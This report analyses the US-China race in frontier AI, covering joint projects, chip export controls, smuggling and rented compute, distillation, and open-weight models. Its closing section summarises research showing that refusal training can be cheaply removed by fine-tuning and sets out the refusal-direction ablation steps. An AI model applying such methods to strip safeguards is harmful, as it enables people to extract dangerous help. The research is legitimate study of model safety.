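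The project would run on American chips. Its most obvious weakness is that the US government could stop it by refusing to sell them, which the blueprint assumes won't happen. Scale is also a problem, because in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the other six G7 members had 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five large sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, but the American total will have grown by then.

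Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster it runs on will cost about $20 billion. They quote a warning that such projections are unreliable, and several forecasts they cite are much higher. Slow decisions could also make the project fail, since members would have to agree on sites, spending and who gets what. The blueprint therefore proposes that appointed managers run the project with a good deal of independence, which leaves the member governments less control over those managers.

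Even a failed attempt to reach the frontier could leave members with better data centres and more expertise. A successful one might make the race more dangerous, because an extra team can raise the chance of disaster in Armstrong and his co-authors' race model. The added danger would be smaller if the members accepted second place and concentrated on reliability, as the blueprint suggests. Their differing interests would also make it harder for any one leader to seize or withhold the models.

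#### A project that includes China

A joint project of the United States, China and others could in principle end the race instead of adding a competitor. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else.

A joint body would hold the model's weights. It could encrypt them and divide the key among the members, so that no country could take the weights and run the model without the others' agreement. But engineers from every member would need to work on the model, and any of them might smuggle out the methods, if not the weights. The project could also collapse if either power suspected the other of running a secret project at home, and work on algorithms is much harder to detect than data centres. ITER, the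 fusion reactor in France that the United States, China and Russia are building with other partners, shows that such rivals can share a large scientific project. However, it is many years late, and fusion power doesn't threaten to give one partner a military advantage.

Democracies would have to decide what China could do with the finished model. If Beijing could use it freely, the joint project would aid the repression that advocates of democratic AI want to prevent. If not, Beijing would have little reason to give up its own laboratories. A single project with no competitors is also the arrangement that Davidson and his co-authors consider most vulnerable to a coup. Splitting control between governments that distrust each other would provide some protection, since plotters would have to evade or overcome both.

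#### A citizens' assembly for the world

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) proposes to leave the models where they are and change who judges how fast they should advance. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wrote the essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think those racing to build frontier AI have a reason to slow down but don't trust one another. They compare them to hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who leave to chase hares once they suspect that someone else will.

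AI companies and governments need a way to check that their rivals are still cooperating on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators, but Landemore and Tang point out that the companies choose those evaluators and define the danger thresholds themselves. A rival company might not believe the results, and a rival government certainly wouldn't. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that represents the world's people and is independent of both companies and governments.

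Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lottery and let them question experts before they decide. A 100-seat assembly that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese people and four Americans. This would give people outside the United States the voice they lack in every other proposal, but many American politicians would reject it for that reason. The Chinese members might not dare to contradict their government, which might itself distrust the idea because one of the two people who proposed it is a Taiwanese official.

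The assembly would also depend on others to act on its decisions. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendation to legalise abortion led to a 2018 referendum in which voters approved the change. In France, the government weakened or dropped many of the climate measures that an assembly proposed in 2020, although President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered. Each assembly answered to a single government that had asked for its advice. A global assembly would have to persuade at least two governments that have not asked for its advice.

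## Whether democracies can keep the lead: chips, data centres and copying

The American lead depends heavily on chips. China has talented researchers, cheap electricity and plenty of data, but it cannot make enough advanced chips, and the companies that can are nearly all in the United States and a few friendly democracies. Those governments can therefore limit China's compute by controlling what a handful of firms sell, though they have no comparable way to stop ideas from spreading.

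### The companies that make advanced chips

| Step | Main companies | Based in |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Making the chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Japan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

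Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that print with it. China can't buy them, so SMIC, its leading chipmaker, uses older machines and prints each layer in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data, and without it a fast processor is idle much of the time.

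American law applies to the foreign companies because they rely on American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, a Dutch or Taiwanese firm may need a licence from Washington to sell something it made at home. But having so few suppliers also endangers the democracies. TSMC makes most of its best chips in Taiwan, so a Chinese blockade of the island would cut off American laboratories' supply too.

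### How the controls have changed

The first broad controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), partly to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

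In January 2025, just before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives both dates.

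Trump's policy on chip sales to China itself has gone back and forth. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips there if they gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. That December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the bureau would review licence applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

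Under the H200 licences, Nvidia could send China at most half as many of the chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Outside testers had to check the chips in the United States, and the US government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through. But Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, restricted the imports, and about 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

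Congress may soon set stricter limits than the president has. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by 4 December its leaders had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence act, which Congress had still to pass:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries.
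- The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to track where they are, or keep some other check on their stock.
- The Match Act would restrict chipmaking tools further. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the limits on foreign companies. ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the first bill would mainly stop him from changing his mind. The Match Act could matter more in the long run, because it would affect how soon China can make good chips itself.

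### Whether the controls hold China back

Chinese executives describe a shortage of chips. Anthropic quotes one, at a large cloud company, who called the effect of supplying China with restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose that quotation to support its own case, but Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, has said similar things. When BIS restricted rented chips in November, he said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. As president of a company with shareholders, Lau has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness.

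Anthropic also writes that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures come from Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire combined the published performance of both companies' chips with estimates of how many each can make. TrendForce's *U.S. Council*, a news item on his report, adds that the share was 5% in 2025 and that he made generous assumptions about Huawei's output. McGuire worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, as ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* notes, so he is defending the policy of an administration he served.

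Epoch AI's own estimate was nearly the same, less than 4% in 2026. It found that Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, even after using stockpiled and smuggled supplies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* was more optimistic, forecasting that SMIC's factory capacity would soon no longer limit Huawei's output. Both could be right, since extra processors are of little use without memory. But if Chinese firms learn to mass-produce that memory, Huawei's output could rise quickly.

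Huawei's share is falling only because Nvidia is growing even faster. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that $12 billion would be at least 60% more than Huawei's AI chip revenue in 2025. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled over the past year to $115.8 billion, so it takes in $12 billion every nine or ten days.

The 4% figure also doesn't mean that Chinese laboratories have only 4% as much compute as American ones. That would be a ratio of 25 to 1, but the Institute for Progress puts the top American laboratories' advantage at about 16 to 1. Part of the difference comes from American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

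### Smuggled and rented chips

Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips. If the charge is right, the servers in this one scheme were worth about as much as Nvidia's legal sales to China in its latest quarter.

Outsiders can't easily count smuggled chips, because their owners hide them in private data centres. A recent study looked for evidence in the models instead. According to The Indian Express, it found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers used Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to buy. This supports earlier claims by American officials about DeepSeek and Moonshot. But the patterns can't show where the chips were, and until recently a Chinese company could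 legally rent Blackwells in another country.

Renting was legal because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The new BIS rule, which took effect in November 2026, is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI's Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 newer and faster chips a year ago.

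Data centres that share work count as one site, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run across them. The rule also covers chips already abroad, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule applies to intermediaries who train models for Chinese companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company that files reports.

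Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers. A Chinese company could hide behind a chain of shell companies, and BIS may also grant licences. It is too early to tell how well the rule works. The investment bank Jefferies thought it might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is several times what Nvidia was earning from licensed sales to China, so renting may have been a much bigger gap in the controls than H200 sales. Nvidia expects to lose nothing, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

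China can also get round the controls with models whose weights their developers have published, since no one needs a licence to download them.

### What distillation can copy

Suppose a laboratory sends Claude a million programming problems and trains its own model on the answers. That model learns to produce similar solutions and, if Claude shows its reasoning, similar reasoning. It learns much less about subjects the problems didn't cover. The answers also don't include Claude's weights, its training data or the methods that made it good at programming. The laboratory would therefore find it hard to build a better model than Claude this way, and would have to wait for the next Claude and copy that.

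A laboratory that copies another's model also needs chips. It must first train a capable model, then adjust it using the other model's answers and run it for customers. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively, so chip controls should make copying harder too.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all condemned what they call distillation attacks. As evidence of how much Chinese laboratories depend on them, Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet, which called distillation a "back door" that the laboratories rely on, and a former ByteDance researcher, who said it spares them the cost of building their own data. Anthropic also accuses the laboratories of using American models to speed up their own research. This advantage is separate from distillation, because a company could have Claude write the code for an experiment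 without training anything on Claude's answers.

Very little of this has been independently confirmed. The best evidence would be the records of who opened the accounts and what they asked, and those belong to the companies making the accusation. A Chinese model that sounds like Claude isn't proof, because the internet is full of text that Claude wrote and any developer may have trained on it. Distillation probably does happen on a large scale, since it is cheap and useful and some people in China admit to it. But nobody outside the companies has shown how many months it saves, and the Institute for Progress's figure of six and a half is a rough estimate.

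The American response to copying has so far consisted mostly of statements and proposals. The White House science office has published a memo on distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law is uncertain, and to help American laboratories share information about suspicious accounts. Sharing would help because a customer banned by one company can move to another. But American companies make money by answering questions, and a patient copier who spreads questions over many accounts is hard to tell apart from many ordinary customers.

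### Whether the controls backfire

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a complete ban on chip sales to China would push the country to build its own chip industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he accepts some limits for national security but believes sales within them keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Nvidia has an obvious interest in these sales, since Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

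Some people without Nvidia's stake agree with parts of his argument. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling China very capable chips, though not the best, so that it has less reason to improve its own. If Huawei's chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, the many phones and other devices it has already sold could help it sell a complete Huawei system worldwide.

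A former congressman compares the chip controls to a mistake he once voted for. In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles to keep American technology from the Chinese armed forces. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as such. He fears the same will happen with AI chips and says, without giving a source, that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison is imperfect because satellite buyers could turn to established foreign manufacturers, whereas no company outside the United States currently sells AI chips as good as Nvidia's. The factories and machines needed to make such chips are also mostly in countries that cooperate with Washington.

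Amodei rejects the idea of making China dependent. "We cannot get the Chinese ‘addicted’ to American chips," he wrote in January, because China will develop its own industry anyway and American chips would only help China in the meantime. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls. The company has a commercial interest in the controls, because its Chinese competitors need the chips and because it buys a great deal of compute itself, so it benefits when more of the supply goes to American customers.

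The H200 episode supports Amodei on this point. Washington offered the chips, and Beijing kept most of them out. A government determined to make its companies use domestic chips won't let them become dependent on foreign ones. But the controls may be part of the reason Beijing is so determined, since they showed that Washington could cut off the supply at any time. If so, selling more chips now would not undo the damage.

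Critics also argue that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese laboratories to use them more efficiently, usually citing DeepSeek's cheaply trained model of early 2025. Anthropic answers that researchers need compute to run the many experiments that finding efficient methods requires. American laboratories can also adopt any method that China publishes and apply it with far more chips. The critics' argument is stronger if Chinese laboratories keep their methods secret, which they may do more often as the competition gets closer.

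The loss of revenue matters less for Nvidia than Huang suggests. Licensed sales to China made up about 2% of its revenue last quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and even $50 billion a year would add only about a tenth to its current sales. ASML has more to lose, because it expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. The Match Act would therefore impose a heavier cost on the Netherlands than on American chip designers.

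The case for the controls depends largely on how long the contest lasts. They reduce China's compute now, but any stronger Chinese chip industry they encourage would do most of its damage in the 2030s. Someone who expects AI to settle the balance of power by 2028 should accept that trade-off. Anthropic expects the next few years to be critical, but it also describes a contest with no finish line, in which the later damage would matter much more.

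### Why Congress questioned Jensen Huang

In December 2026, two House committees and then a Senate committee questioned Huang about whether banned chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia and runs data centres in Southeast Asia. Huang had been in a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), who was then a Megaspeed executive. American officials say she was in contact with a Chinese spy agency. He resigned on 12 November, after reports of this and other affairs, and the board brought him back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him.

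In the House interview, which lasted nearly 12 hours, Nvidia's Huang said that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But the Justice and Commerce Departments say Nvidia had added Megaspeed to its own list of barred customers in June 2025, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Federal prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips, and it denies wrongdoing. According to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), the Justice Department has not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy, as the attorney general said in November. China denies that she was.

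Huang conceded that some American AI chips had reached China illegally, which he used to deny. It is unclear whether he meant Nvidia's chips. According to WXXI News, the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said Huang did not specifically say they were Nvidia's, but Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours* quotes Meeks as saying that Huang admitted this about "some NVIDIA chips". The committees plan to release a transcript.

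Senator Elizabeth Warren linked the government's leniency towards Nvidia to the company's pledge of $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). According to one House member, Huang had told members of the House that the gift and the chip policy were unconnected.

The scandal exposes a weakness in enforcement, though it has no bearing on whether selling chips to China is wise. The government relies on chip companies to check their customers, and a company that turns a customer away may lose the sale. The pressure has already had one useful result. The day before the House interview, Nvidia announced that it would require many foreign customers to use software that tracks chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia used to say that such tracking might not be technically possible.

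### What keeps data centres out of democracies

Chips add to a country's lead only once they are in a data centre with a power supply. In "The Compute Coalition", the Carnegie Endowment paper that found the Emirates the most attractive site, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that slow building does more than high costs to keep data centres out of democracies. They modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth roughly $10 billion over 12 years and calculated what various changes would cost its owner.

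| Change | Cost over the data centre's life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

Delay is so expensive because a data centre of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay postpones more than $2 billion of revenue, which is worth less to the owner the later it arrives, and leaves some of the capital idle. Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model, so the owner can bear even a large increase in its price.

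The main causes of delay are slow permits, queues for grid connections, and shortages of transmission lines and equipment. OpenAI had power at the first part of its Abilene site in 13 months. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI data centres in June 2025, but a year later nobody had started building. The American advantage is also fragile, because a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth in the model, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

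Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore advise governments against subsidies. They suggest faster reviews for projects that use clean energy or pay for grid improvements, and quicker connections for data centres that can cut their power use when electricity is scarce. They also want democracies to speed up one another's investments and to make more of the critical minerals and other supplies they now buy elsewhere.

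The figures are tentative, since companies keep much of the relevant information secret. They are also for a data centre too small to train a frontier model, and they assume that customers will keep paying today's high prices for compute. If those prices fell sharply, a month's delay would cost less, and subsidies and cheap power would matter more. But the main conclusion seems sound, because a developer that has paid for expensive chips loses money every month it can't switch them on.

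### How long a lead these measures could sustain

Better chip controls would lengthen the American lead only gradually. According to the Institute for Progress, a 16-to-1 advantage in compute should be worth about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount of time, each is worth about three and a quarter months. On that assumption, even halving China's compute would extend the lead by only about three months.

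| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Basis | Lead without copying |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | A study Anthropic cites, assuming tighter controls | 11 months |
| 16 | Institute for Progress, top laboratories | 13 months |
| 25 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 15 months |
| 50 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2027 | 18 months |
| 170 | Needed for a two-year lead | 24 months |

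These figures are rough because the ratios measure different things and the value of a doubling comes from a single estimate. The rows for 25 and 50 show roughly what might happen if China had to rely on Huawei's chips alone. No government could achieve that soon, since Chinese companies already own many American chips and will keep smuggling some in.

Distillation would shorten all of these leads. If the Institute for Progress is right about its effect, the 18-month lead in the table would fall to about 12 months. The lead could shrink further, because a laboratory with only enough chips to make the copy can stay within about seven months of the frontier. Protecting the lead therefore requires both chip controls and measures against distillation.

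Under present policies, the most likely lead is around seven months. If the new rule on rented chips works, the three bills pass and American companies prevent most distillation, the lead could plausibly grow to 12 to 15 months. That would meet the lower end of Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months, but these measures alone don't look sufficient to reach the upper end.

Anthropic expects the lead to help companies extend it, as those with more compute discover better methods and use AI to develop the next AI. That could add months that this arithmetic leaves out. But faster progress could also shorten the lead, because China would need less time to reach a level the Americans had already reached. Each month of the lead would then mean a larger difference in ability.

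A longer lead would not necessarily last either. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that supports export controls, concludes that they can at best slow China down. The first sign of trouble would probably be Chinese firms making large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei lacks most. Huawei could then use far more of the processors that SMIC can make, and the lead from chips would start to shrink even if nobody smuggled, rented or copied anything.

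## Open research and open-weight models

The American advantage in chips matters less once a developer publishes the research and models it has produced with them. A Chinese engineer can read an American paper the day it appears, and an interior ministry can download an open-weight model as easily as a university can. People who want democracies to build frontier AI therefore have to decide how much of that work should be public.

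### Three kinds of openness

| What the developer publishes | What a rival gains | What the rival still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Ways to test a model and keep it under control | A reason to use them, if it doesn't care about safety |
| Methods that raise capability | A recipe that works, without the cost of the failed experiments | Chips, data and engineers |
| Weights | A finished model to run, alter or copy from | The recipe, the training data and the next model |

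A laboratory that reads about a better training method still has to pay for the training, so a country with more chips benefits more from the same paper. If the laboratory can download a model's weights, it can use the model without paying to train it.

A government needs chips to run an open-weight model, but not many. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026). Compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A working system would need somewhat more chips, but still far fewer than the roughly 750 that a Chinese company may now rent abroad without its supplier needing a licence. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop a government from running such a model.

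Weights alone don't let outsiders reproduce a model. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) points out that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of "open source," also requires code and information about the training data. Most leading "open-source" models don't come with these.

Safety research is harder to separate from capability research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, hoping it would help make AI do what people want. The method later helped turn language models into products that millions of people use, so a paper on safety also gave competitors something commercially valuable.

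### Bostrom's analysis

Much of the theory comes from Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The paper predates today's large language models, and Bostrom mostly used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly.

Bostrom expects openness to speed up progress modestly, because more people can use each idea and researchers waste less time repeating one another's work. A single laboratory that chose to publish would probably speed up progress, but a rule that forced every company to publish might slow it, because companies would invest less if they couldn't profit from their discoveries.

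He is more worried about competition. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose that making an AI safe takes six months of work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a nine-month lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a four-month lead, which is what closed models have over open-weight ones this year, has to give up first place or skip some of the safety work. The same problem arises if making an AI safe also makes it slower or less capable.

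Openness also makes a small group less likely to monopolise AI, and Bostrom finds this attractive. But it leaves more actors to coordinate, which he thinks could be catastrophic if some future technology favours attack over defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a destructive microbe and nobody could afford to defend against it, each additional actor with that ability would make a disaster more likely.

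Outsiders can help with safety. Bostrom suggests that developers can more easily fool themselves about their AI's safety than about its capability, since capability tests have clearer results. He therefore favours openness about safety techniques, risks and goals, but is much more cautious about sharing science and code once very advanced AI is near. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people who work on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many justifiably feared concentrating the power to create AGI.

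A promise to share can also reduce enmity between developers, and so reduce the pressure to race. But Bostrom points out that a policy of openness isn't a credible promise if the developer can reverse it. OpenAI, which he cited as a new laboratory with openness built into its brand, later reversed its policy. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety.

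His analysis implies that if open methods make compute the main difference between developers, they favour the country with the most compute, a point both sides tend to overlook. That country is the United States, so it might keep its lead even if everyone published their methods. Publishing weights harms the leader more because it gives away what the compute produced.

### What American laboratories took from DeepSeek

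In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning from users and didn't explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published its weights and a paper describing the training.

The method that DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimisation, is fairly simple:

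1. The model answers the same question several times, say eight.
2. A program checks the answers. Suppose two are right and score 1, while six are wrong and score 0.
3. The developer compares each score with the group's average of 0.25 and divides by the spread of the scores. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones and less likely to produce answers like the others.

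An older method, which OpenAI published in 2017, usually needs a second large model to estimate how well the first is doing. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

American developers adopted the method within weeks. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, used it in February 2025 for a new version of its Tülu model. Nvidia used it that spring for its Llama-Nemotron models, which it had also trained on answers from R1. Nvidia reported that the largest of them beat R1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. It had built that model on Meta's Llama, so American and Chinese developers were borrowing from each other. Closed laboratories rarely say whose methods they use, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI or Anthropic learned from the paper.

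The case fits Bostrom's theory quite well. The method spread quickly, and laboratories that had been far behind OpenAI could build their own reasoning models, although China did not take the lead. R1 also increased competition, and Altman responded by saying that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

### Who builds on whose models

Chinese models overtook American ones in 2025 on most measures of open-weight use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models and found that Chinese models passed American ones in downloads in late July 2025. Lambert campaigns for more American investment in open models, so the finding helps his case, but other counts also show Chinese models ahead. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a narrow Chinese lead in a Stanford analysis, and DonanımHaber's *Çin'in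 açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives later figures from Hugging Face.

| Measure | China | United States | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | The Decoder |
| Hugging Face downloads of language models, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | DonanımHaber |
| Total downloads of tracked models by March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
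| New models built on tracked ones, February 2026 | 70% | About 26% | Lambert and Brand |

Europe led briefly after ChatGPT appeared, thanks to Mistral, but its share of new models built on existing models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026.

Researchers have made a similar choice. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined papers about language models. Among the papers that used a single model family, 22% used Alibaba's Qwen, 1.9% used Google's open-weight Gemma and 0.7% used OpenAI's open-weight models. Chinese models made up about 60% of the open-weight choices in this group.

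Downloads are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand explain that automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models, while a company that serves millions of customers may download a model once. Downloads are an even poorer guide to the frontier. Among Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. Qwen owes much of its lead to small models that nobody would consider a military asset.

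However, China also leads among large open-weight models. The same summary says that most American open models with more than 100 billion weights published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, though some of these were only compressed or converted to run on particular chips. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which covers the autumn report, puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores. It gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.

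The American models that do exist are popular. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with what is typical for its size and age. They found that OpenAI's larger open model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the typical number, while DeepSeek V3.2 had far fewer than is typical. American developers seem to be held back more by a shortage of new models than by a lack of demand.

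Chinese laboratories have generally kept their best models open. Alibaba's newest large model is closed, but Moonshot recently published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. People's Daily belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and the article is celebratory, but anyone can check that the weights are available.

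This could change. Blaze Media reports that DeepSeek has raised more than $7 billion and Moonshot about $2 billion, and their investors will want a return. A laboratory that is behind gains users and goodwill by giving its model away, but it has more to sell once it catches up. The Chinese state has its own reason to favour openness. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that cheap open models help factories, logistics firms and robot makers adopt AI, which produces data from the physical world.

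### The case for open models from democracies

Supporters of open models say that closed ones leave users dependent on a few companies. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a technology company shouldn't hand its core abilities to a "black box" it can't control. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but the worry is realistic. Global Times mentions that foreign users briefly lost access to Claude Fable 5 this summer because of American restrictions. Governments can't cut off access in this way to a model that people already have on their own computers.

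Poorer countries have more basic reasons to use open models. Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie ?* explains that American models often require a credit card, a subscription and a connection to servers in the United States, and that export rules block some countries altogether. Small open models avoid these problems. The largest ones need expensive chips, which a hospital in Malawi would still have to rent.

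Open weights also let outsiders examine a model's inner workings, which they can't do through a company's website. Academic safety research relies on this access, and much of it now uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights, American universities would lose many of the models they study.

Some people conclude from these benefits that democracies should supply the open models the rest of the world builds on. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "leading open models founded on American values", because such models could become global standards in business and research. It proposed giving academics and start-ups better access to compute, and left developers free to decide what to release.

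Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that closing American models would keep them from universities, small firms and allies, but not from China, which could steal them. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it doesn't rely on selling access to models for its income. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it published. Nvidia, which has become one of the largest American publishers of open models, has an even simpler interest because it optimises those models for its own chips, as Hugging Face observes in the summer report.

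It's less clear what influence a supplier gets. Someone who has downloaded Qwen can keep using it even if the Chinese government objects, and can retrain it to remove censorship. Control over future versions gives the supplier some leverage, as do the tools and chips that people buy to go with a model. But much of the freedom that attracts users to open models comes from the supplier's inability to take them back, which would limit an American supplier's influence too.

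### What a release gives away

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can undo that training. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model on one chip for less than $200. Its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell to about 1%.

Retraining isn't even necessary. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) that a simple edit can do the same:

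1. They gave a model harmful and harmless requests and recorded the activity inside it.
2. They subtracted the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result was a pattern that makes the model refuse.
3. They changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce that pattern.

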